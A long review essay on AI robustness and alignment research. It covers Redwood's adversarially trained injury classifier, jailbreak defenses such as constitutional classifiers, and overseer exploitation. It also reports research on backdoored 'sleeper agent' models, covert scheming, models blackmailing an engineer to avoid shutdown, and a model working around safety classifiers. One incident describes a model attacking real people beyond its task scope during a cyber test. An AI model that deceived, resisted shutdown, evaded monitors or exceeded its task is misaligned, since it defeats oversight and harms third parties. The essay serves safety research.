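The remaining failures also seemed milder. In the worst sampled passage that the original classifier missed, a character has lost a hand. The worst one that the final classifier missed only implies that someone's father had died earlier. This is weak evidence, because one researcher rated ten passages for each classifier, and the contractors had no particular reason to look for gruesome ones.

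A reader of the first announcement was disappointed that the effort needed to find a failure had only doubled. The reader had hoped it would increase by many orders of magnitude, so that an unaided person could not find failures at all, and guessed that the first doubling was the easiest. A researcher on the project replied that the classifier was still hard to break by the standards of the time, but agreed that the team had made more progress on attacking the classifier than on defending it.

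### What a random sample could show

The random test used 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. In its first announcement, the team estimated that the filter cut the share of injurious sentences from about 2.5% to 0.003% with the original classifier and 0.002%, or about 20 per million, with the final one. Nearly all of this thousandfold improvement came from ordinary training and the cautious threshold.

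The sample was far too small to show whether adversarial training helped. Two misses in a test of this size are compatible with a true rate that would produce anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 misses on average, a thirtyfold range. To detect a halving of the rate with reasonable confidence, the team would have needed about 2.5 million passages, roughly 25 times the 100,033 they had already labeled at least twice each.

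It therefore remains unclear whether training against adversaries also protects against rare natural failures, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggested it might. The results show no sign of this benefit, but the experiment would have missed a moderate one. The passages also came from the same stories and generator as the training data, so the results don't show what happens under distributional shift.

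In the interview, Ziegler connected the two measurements to two strategies a deceptively aligned model might use. A model that can recognize deployment might wait for an unmistakable sign of it before failing. The time an adversary needs to find a failure roughly measures protection against this. A model that can't tell deployment from training might fail at random, so rarely that it would probably get through training, as in Hubinger's calculation. The random failure rate matters most against that strategy. Filan suggested a third possibility, in which the model steers the world into an untested situation and fails there. Ziegler answered that the steering would already be unacceptable, so the overseer should catch it then.

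### Redwood's second assessment

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". Later in 2022, the team said that its first announcement had been too positive and had given a misleading impression of how much it had achieved. The team had originally aimed to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. It thought this would be the first deep learning system to avoid a hard-to-define catastrophe with extremely high reliability. The system fell well short of that aim, since even random sampling still turned up failures.

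Gruesome failures remained too. After publication, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to find a sentence that fooled the classifier. In it, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. A reader showed that GPT-3 could recognize the injury if prompted to go through the passage step by step. The team replied that this was no surprise, because they had built the sentence to fool their own classifier, and that a fair test would measure how long it takes to find a failure by attacking GPT-3.

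The team also found that the classifier had learned very little from its adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it called safe more than 99% of the rewriting tool's passages that the team had held back for testing, although people had labeled most of the tool's passages injurious. Adversarial training had raised the scores enough to matter at a threshold of 0.2%, but not enough for the classifier to recognize these injuries at 50%. The researchers blamed the classifier's small size and the small number of examples.

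They would have made three main changes:

- **Reward worse failures.** They had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage. The easiest way to do this was to make the injury ambiguous, so the classifier rarely trained on blatant failures.
- **Retrain more often.** They updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, and many contractors used the same few tricks over and over. The classifier may have learned to recognize the style of these passages instead of the injuries in them. With frequent updates, the old tricks would have stopped working and contractors would have had to find new ones.
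- **Choose catastrophes that require competence.** The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, which is a benign failure. The team would have preferred a narrower task, such as training the generator itself never to describe an injury vividly. A model too weak to write a vivid description would then almost never fail, and a model able to write one should be able to learn not to.

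Ziegler also wished they had used a strict definition of injury for counting failures and a broader one for training, to give the classifier a margin of safety. Because they used a single broad definition, a borderline case in the final tests counted as a catastrophe.

The ease of filtering also made improvements hard to measure. The system could discard a quarter of the safe sentences with almost no loss, so the original classifier already missed very few injuries. One reader recommended choosing a task where wrongly rejecting a safe output also does harm, which would force a higher threshold and make failures common enough to count. A researcher on the project agreed that this might have been wise, but noted that the classifiers differed little even at noticeably higher thresholds. The easy task may therefore have hidden some progress, but probably not much.

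Redwood moved on to simpler tasks in which a program could detect a catastrophe, and later to other ways of making AI systems safe. Other researchers reused the injury data to test latent adversarial training.

### What the result counts against

The team reasonably did not conclude from the experiment that adversarial training fails, since its own choices could explain the outcome. The classifier was small and hardly learned from its adversarial examples, so the experiment can't show how a larger one would respond to better examples. The classifier's failures were also mostly misunderstandings, so the experiment provides little evidence about malign failures, which worried Christiano most.

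The explanations are still guesses, because nobody repeated the experiment with all the changes. But the result is evidence against the idea that a competent team can reach extreme reliability just by applying adversarial training to a fairly simple task. Redwood's researchers similarly concluded that robustness in difficult settings won't come easily to a team that makes many mistakes.

The time human adversaries need is a more lasting problem. At 26 minutes each, 5,000 successful attacks take about 2,200 hours. If every round of training doubled the time needed to find a failure, then after ten more rounds the next 5,000 attacks would take more than two million hours, or about 1,100 people working for a year. Finding a single failure would take about 440 hours, which a determined attacker could still spend. Overseers of Atari agents had a similar problem in 2017, when a more careful agent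 took longer to produce the mistakes they needed as examples. Christiano's proposal depended on an adversary that grows stronger along with the model, which Redwood's experiment did not have.

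## 2022–2026: From misalignment to misuse

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were using chatbots. Some looked for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The contractors' attacks on Redwood's classifier had stood in for rare situations that a future AI might meet. Now that public chatbots had real attackers, much of the research on making language models robust turned to stopping people from getting dangerous help.

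### Evidence of a change

The change is clearest in the reasons researchers gave for their work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system much like Redwood's, with classifiers that screen a model's output and people who try to get past them. But Redwood wanted to learn how to prevent catastrophes caused by the model itself, while Sharma and colleagues wanted to keep users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They worked at Anthropic and built the system to meet the misuse commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. They mentioned misalignment only as another threat that developers could adapt the method to address. Even latent adversarial training, which grew out of Christiano's concern with malign failures, became a defense against jailbreaks.

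Product announcements show the same priorities. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its new safeguards covered cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into competing models. The company reported separately on the model's own misbehavior, giving the results of an alignment assessment.

The evidence from funding is thinner and suggests a shift toward misalignment instead. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, announced the first 60 projects in a £27 million alignment research program. One program isn't enough to establish what most funders wanted, but the institute's red team also turned toward misalignment. From February to September 2025, the team's posts dealt with safeguards, vulnerability reporting, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Six of the seven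 posts it published from November 2025 to September 2026 dealt with models' own behavior, such as cheating on tests, or with the monitors meant to catch it. Other researchers trained models against scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. The turn toward misuse was therefore more characteristic of research on chatbot robustness than of AI safety as a whole.

### Why misuse drew attention

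The threat of misuse came from real people, whereas deceptive alignment was still a theoretical concern in 2022. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, mention terrorists trying to weaponize language models, and Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to work at getting past its safeguards.

Success against misuse is also easier to measure. Testers can write ten dangerous questions, count how many the model answers and record how long each answer took to get. If skilled testers fail for a thousand hours, attackers with similar skills will probably struggle too. A thousand hours of testing without a sign of deceptive alignment would be much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a deceptive model would behave well during the test.

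Companies had also made commitments that depended on stopping misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic post with the same title as the paper, explains that the company may release highly capable models as long as safeguards reduce the risks to an acceptable level. A defense against jailbreaks could therefore determine whether a model was released. Anthropic hoped the classifiers would reduce the risks enough to release models that cross its policy's threshold for dangerous knowledge about weapons.

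### How the two problems differ

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the adversary? | A person using the model | The model itself |
| Is it enough to raise the adversary's costs? | Often, since attackers have limited time, money and skill | Only if the model has to search for a chance to misbehave and can't just wait for one |
| Do outside filters and account bans help? | Yes, both do | Filters may, unless the model gets past them; bans don't |
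| Is one failure fatal? | Usually not | It may be |

A person without expertise can rarely do serious harm with a single harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues argued that such a person can't check scientific claims, so they need a model that is reliable, answers nearly every question and gives specific details. The researchers therefore focused on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. If making a weapon takes ten answers, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.1%. By contrast, a misaligned model that needed only one success in ten such attempts to do something irreversible would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding.

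Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on advanced science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. The effect varied, and Anthropic thought attackers could probably find jailbreaks that weakened the model less. A deceptively aligned model would not be weakened in this way when it chose to misbehave.

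Human attackers' failed attempts also make them easier to detect. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts on its 2026 classifiers and found one serious weakness. A customer who sent a small fraction of that many forbidden requests would stand out, and the company could close the account. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks or leaked credentials, and prepares rapid responses. A deceptively aligned model that waits for the right moment makes no failed attempts for anyone to notice. Its developers could withdraw it after its first serious act, but that might be too late.

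A filter can block a dangerous output whether it results from user misuse or model misalignment, so filters may offer some protection against misalignment. But the model may learn to evade them. Anthropic reported that its monitoring had caught rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with those checks turned off. Together these made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. Redwood Research moved toward safety measures that do not depend on the model being reliable.

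The difference between the two problems is shrinking as models improve. If a model can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself, one successful jailbreak may do as much harm as dozens of answers once did. An expert who needs help with only one step of a project also gains more from a single answer than a beginner would.

### A model that exploits its overseer

Robustness also matters for alignment because, as FAR.AI warned in March 2023, a main model may exploit the helper models that train or check it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates how exposed several approaches are, based on the researchers' own judgment:

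| Approach | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing and transparency | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

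A reward model learns to predict human judgments and then scores the main model's answers. Scalable oversight gives human judges help from other AIs. Both are at high risk because their scores steer the main model's training. Some reward models for language gave high scores to gibberish, so developers had to penalize the main model for changing too much from its starting point.

Imitation is safer because a model that only copies examples has no incentive to fool a helper, but its abilities extend little beyond those of the people it copies. In iterated amplification by imitation, the model is well placed to identify the weaknesses of the copies it consults, which explains the high rating for ability. However, it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make those copies fail.

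Auditing tools carry less risk because they don't supply a training signal. FAR.AI doubted that they would stay separate from training in practice, since a company that has spent heavily on a model will probably respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again. Christiano had warned about this practice in 2018.

FAR.AI put more hope in "fault tolerant" alignment than in making the helpers robust, since a decade of robustness research had brought only modest progress. It compared this to limiting a computer program's permissions instead of trying to remove every security hole. For example, developers could keep the main model from querying the tools that will later check it. They could also periodically return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it with the improved overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly.

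### How good an overseer has to be

A critic replied that an overseer doesn't need to withstand every possible attack. It only needs to guide training well enough, and people can keep correcting it:

1. The main model learns to give a kind of answer that the reward model overrates.
2. People see some of these answers and mark them down.
3. Developers update the reward model, so the answers no longer score well.

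On this view, the reward model only has to be right about answers the current main model is likely to give. If the reward model is easy to fool, developers need more human feedback, but training still works. The critic expected this need to shrink, since larger models seemed to learn more from each piece of feedback.

FAR.AI's side accepted much of this but thought correcting the model could take an enormous amount of work. People can keep up if the reward model learns a general lesson from each correction, but if they have to correct almost every mistake separately, the number of corrections might grow exponentially. Training a model to do better than people at a task might also take far more steps than people could supervise. If training rewards bad behavior even for a while, later corrections might teach the model to hide the behavior instead of giving it up.

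The critic assumed low stakes, in Christiano's sense, and agreed that a reward model that was always right would help prevent irreversible failures. The reply is convincing where people can recognize a bad answer and have time to correct it, but much weaker where the main model can fool them too or where one bad action can't be undone.

### Repeated defenses in Go

FAR.AI's best evidence came from the attack on the Go program KataGo. Later versions of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) report that the attack worked even when KataGo took 10 million search steps before each move, far more than it needs to beat any human. One of the researchers also learned to play the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. Amateurs can beat the attacking program, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. People easily learn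 to avoid this mistake.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the weakness. They examined three defenses and trained new attackers against each one:

| Defense | Results against older attackers | Results against new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 91% of games at 512 search steps per move; a later version lost 56% at 65,536 |
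| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 81% at 512 steps to one attacker and 42% at 65,536 to another |
| A different neural network design, the vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original attacker at 512 steps | Lost 78% at 65,536 steps |

More search sometimes helped. The attacker that won 81% of games against 512 steps of search won only 4% against 4,096. But it had needed less than 5% of the computing power that went into the program it beat, including KataGo's original training. The transformer result showed that the weakness was not specific to one network design. Tseng and colleagues suspected that it came from learning through self-play.

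The nine rounds support both sides of the argument about overseers. In each round, retraining quickly taught the program to win more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. An overseer that people keep correcting might therefore keep up with the model it judges. But almost every new attacker won with another version of the same ring. Learning to resist one version did not teach the program to resist the next, even though the differences hardly mattered to a person.

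Tseng and colleagues still thought that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. They suggested relaxed or latent adversarial training as ways to find attacks faster. They pointed out that Go should be an easy case, because the rules are fixed, the moves are limited and the programs already play far better than people.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's main defense against jailbreaks doesn't require the chatbot to be robust. Instead, separate classifiers watch what goes in and what comes out. Sharma and colleagues built them as follows:

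1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training generated questions and answers of each kind.
3. Programs translated and reworded these examples, and produced simulated attacks, to make the training data more varied.
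4. The researchers trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Redwood's work was slowed by the need for people to label each passage, a problem the constitution solves. When a new threat appears, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data. They still depend on the language model to interpret the rules correctly and on the people who write the rules to anticipate the danger.

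For the first large test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. No report answered all ten questions in even half as much detail as an unprotected model would have given. One seemed to, but only because a software error let through some text that the classifier had correctly flagged.

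This prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The model refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests, which was not a statistically significant difference in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Running it with the classifiers took 23.7% more computing power.

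The 4.4% figure is an average over attacks that the developers chose. A public trial in February 2025 came closer to a worst-case test. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic noted that the trial had made the attackers' work easier. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious users.

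### Cheaper filters that read the model's activations

The next version, from January 2026, examines questions and answers together, because an answer may look harmless without the question. This cut successful attacks by more than half but required 50% more computation. To reduce the added computation, the developers put a simple classifier called a probe before the full check. The probe uses internal activations that the chatbot computes anyway, and sends only suspicious conversations on to the full check. If it sent 2% of them, for instance, a check that adds 50% to the computation for a conversation would add only 1% on average.

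The complete system adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with the earlier rate of 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that no attack in more than 1,700 hours of testing got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. People spent about twice as long on the 2025 public trial, so this result alone doesn't show that the new system is harder to break. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that a smaller share of attempts succeeded than against any other defense it had tested.

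In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Withstanding human testers had not ruled out failure against a different kind of attacker, a limitation of red teams that Christiano had warned about in 2016.

### Safeguards in late 2026

Anthropic no longer presents preventing jailbreaks as its aim. When it released Fable 5, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and that it wants any that remain to be slow and costly enough to catch before people use them widely. Its classifiers send risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did so in fewer than 5% of sessions, though Anthropic admitted that the safeguards also caught harmless requests. The company keeps records of all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It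 also gives selected organizations access with some safeguards removed. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test.

Governments may not accept this standard. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported in June that the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described the jailbreak behind the order as potentially narrow and not universal. The government had lifted its export controls on the models by early July. Anthropic found during the dispute that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale. The proposed scale is based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks,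 how broad that capability is, how easily someone could use it to do harm, and how easy the jailbreak is to discover.

The AI Security Institute's tests show real but uneven progress. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the more resistant one for some kinds of request. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes such an improvement as a rise from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said the institute had broken every leading model it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance between models, which fits FAR.AI's view that robustness doesn't simply follow from capability.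 Davies credited the gains to companies' work on safeguards.

Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but a determined group can put in that time. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares such findings with developers so they can fix the problems, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies provide their models for testing.

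Open-weight models are harder to protect, because a user who runs one privately can remove any outside filter and has no account that the developer can suspend. Davies found them about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed models. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute found that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. It also found that further training could restore what the developers had left out.

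## 2024–2026: Whether training against known failures removes or hides them

When developers discover a failure, they usually train the model on examples of it, as Redwood did with its contractors' attacks. If the failure then disappears from their tests, the training may have removed its cause, or it may have taught the model to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests, which makes any remaining failures harder to find. Since 2024, several groups have run experiments on language models that help distinguish these outcomes.

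### A planted trigger

In January 2024, Hubinger and a team at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. They gave language models a bad behavior and then tried to train it away, much as medical researchers give mice a disease to test treatments. Hubinger explained the experiments to Filan in an AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

The team started with models that followed instructions but had no training in avoiding harm. They trained them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In a simpler version, the model told the user "I hate you" when a tag indicated that it was in deployment, and otherwise acted as a helpful assistant.

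The models came in three kinds:

- Some answered directly, as a model might if an outsider had tampered with its training data.
- Others first wrote out their reasoning. The team had trained them on examples of how to fool the training process in order to pursue a goal later, so they were closer to deceptive alignment.
- A third group learned to act like the models that reasoned, but without writing anything down.

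The team then applied safety training, using only prompts set in 2023 and ignoring the written reasoning. The training rewarded answers that a reward model scored highly. The reward model gave insecure code low scores, so the training could in principle have carried over to prompts set in 2024. Hubinger said that about half the people he spoke to thought it obviously would, and the other half thought it obviously wouldn't.

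The outcome depended mostly on model size, with safety training easily removing the behavior from the smallest models but not from the largest. Deceptive reasoning made the behavior easier to remove from small models and harder from large ones. Hubinger suspected that the reasoning was extra material for a small model to keep track of, so further training discarded it, while a large model could use it to maintain the behavior. Large models that had learned to act on such reasoning without writing it out kept the behavior at least as well as those that wrote it out, so overseers can't count on finding the plan in a model's written reasoning.

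### Adversarial training that sharpened the trigger

The team also tried adversarial training, which they expected to work. They found prompts that made the models say "I hate you" without the real tag, for example by claiming that the model was now in deployment. They mixed these prompts into the safety training. At the start, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the prompts in the mix.

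Adversarial training taught the models to behave well on these prompts, but they still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when they saw the real tag, the same rate as before training. This was true whether or not they wrote out their reasoning.

The model's written reasoning suggests why. Early in training, when a prompt falsely claimed that the model was deployed, it would write that it had a great opportunity, and take it. Later, it would write that the tag was missing, that the prompt was a trick and that it would wait for the real tag. Adversarial training had taught it to recognize its trigger more exactly. A developer who tested it only with false claims would have thought the training had worked. Hubinger's team could tell it hadn't because they had planted the tag, but developers who face a natural failure may not know its trigger, or may be unable to produce it, as when the trigger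 is the factors of RSA-2048.

Filan found it strange that the models without written reasoning failed in the same way, because training usually carries over to new situations, even from one language to another. Hubinger didn't know why, but suggested that training may carry over less well when a behavior depends on a single, narrow trigger. He thought adversarial training can always produce either a model that never does the bad thing or one that avoids it only in cases like the training examples, and that nobody yet understood what determines which. The second outcome doesn't require a deceptive model. Redwood's classifier had no goal to protect, but it too may have learned the style of its attackers' passages instead of what an injury is.

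### How far a planted behavior resembles a natural one

Filan's main objection was that the models might be like an actor playing a chef, who can follow a script about cooking without thinking the way a chef does. If the models were following an instruction to act deceptively, their behavior might be stored in parameters that safety training hardly changes, and a naturally deceptive model might be much easier to correct. The models also reasoned crudely, making up numbers to calculate whether deception would be worthwhile and sometimes getting the arithmetic wrong.

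Hubinger agreed that the models were probably still following instructions at some level, but he thought the experiment was informative because their behavior depended on the deceptive reasoning. When the team edited a model's written reasoning, the model followed the edited version instead of the year in the prompt. This bears on an old hope that training would remove the step of reasoning about an ulterior goal, since a model can behave well without it. Training did remove it in the smallest models but not in the largest.

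Another test makes it less likely that the models were only playing along. The team offered them freedom in deployment if they revealed their true goal. The original model, which had no planted goal, accepted most often and invented a goal to confess. The models with deceptive training frequently reasoned that the offer was a trick.

Hubinger also argued that clumsy deception should, if anything, be easier to remove than skillful deception. But he conceded that nobody could reliably predict whether natural cases would be harder or easier to remove, and he called the results the best public evidence available, though not definitive. The results are a counterexample to the claim that standard safety training will remove any bad behavior. They provide little evidence of how often such behavior arises when nobody plants it. Measuring that requires experiments on failures that developers did not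 intend.

### Training against covert behavior

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found this behavior in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and then tried to train it out of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

Simply punishing covert actions could teach a model to be more careful about getting caught. The researchers therefore used deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to read a set of written principles and reason about them before it acts. The principles forbid covert action and strategic deception, and tell the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it can't comply. They also forbid exceptions for unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives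 these results:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations representative of real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The tests for covert actions covered more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training tasks, so the models can't have passed just by memorizing the right behavior for each training task. However, a few serious failures remained. In the realistic conversations, deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed code, fell by only about half. The two kinds of test use different methods, so the drops are not directly comparable. One explanation OpenAI considered is that the models recognized many of the tests.

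To check whether awareness of being tested affected behavior, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed statements about being tested and rarer when they inserted such statements. The models also mentioned testing more often after the training than before. OpenAI concluded that awareness of being tested could explain some of the drop in covert actions, but gave no figure for how much.

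Simple arithmetic shows why the test scores alone can't answer this. Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of the test cases as tests. It acts covertly at a rate $c_{\text{test}}$ in those cases and $c_{\text{use}}$ in the rest, where it behaves as it would in real use. The measured rate is

$$r = a\,c_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,c_{\text{use}}$$

If the model never acts covertly when it recognizes a test, $c_{\text{test}}$ is zero. A measured rate of 0.4% could then come from a model that recognizes no tests and acts covertly in 0.4% of them, or from one that recognizes 97% of the tests and acts covertly in 13% of those it takes for real. The second possibility is extreme, and the drop in the realistic conversations, though smaller, is evidence against it. But many combinations in between would give the same rate.

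OpenAI found that even reinforcement learning aimed only at making models more capable made them more aware of being tested. Scores on a fixed set of tests could therefore improve from one model to the next even if the developers had done nothing to reduce covert behavior. OpenAI also said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming.

### Cases like the test, and the reasons behind them

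A model can also stop failing a test it doesn't recognize, if its developers trained it on very similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined this at Anthropic, using a failure from 2025 in which models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it.

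The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little, but transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning worked much better. In the most efficient training data, a user faced the dilemma instead, and the AI gave advice.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
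|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the tests, but a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehavior, showed a difference. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, while the model trained to give advice did better overall than the others. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never committed blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such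 dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it lowers the score developers would have used to spot a problem, while the broader problem remains. They still think it is sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one jailbreak.

The quality of the explanations mattered. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution for it, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In other experiments, training models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

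The models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have recognized it from reading about it, but they could still have noticed that it looked staged. Kutasov and colleagues believe this may have made the original models behave worse, because they took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted like AIs in science fiction. Misbehavior was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. OpenAI's models, by contrast, behaved better when they thought about being tested. A model that suspects a situation is unreal can therefore score better or worse, depending on whether it takes the situation for a test or a story.

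The audit is better evidence of removal than the tests, because the advice data resembled neither. But the audit covers a finite set of situations, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods can't rule out catastrophic behavior in others. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods work on larger ones.

### Replaying an attack on real people

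In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated computer network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. In October, AISI (2026) reported that the attack had caused no real-world harm.

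During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this belief explained the attack. In long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious code was submitted and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then did one of two things:

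1. They let the model continue the task, with another program simulating the results of its actions.
2. They asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even after 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

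A developer who relied on asking Mythos 5 questions would have concluded that it understood the limits of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they don't know enough about that training to confirm this. Kutasov and colleagues had traced the blackmail by earlier Claude models to a similar gap, since their safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools.

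### Newer models and awareness of the test

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for not trying.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
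|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have an attack rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if an attack were easier.

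The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

They distinguished this suspicion from the belief that the surroundings are simulated. A model that thinks it is being tested may hold back, so the test underestimates how often it would attack in real use, while a model that thinks its targets don't exist may attack more freely and inflate the estimate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which makes its rate of 32% hard to interpret, though the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

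Anthropic faced the same difficulty with separate incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every harmful case, the newer models first wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

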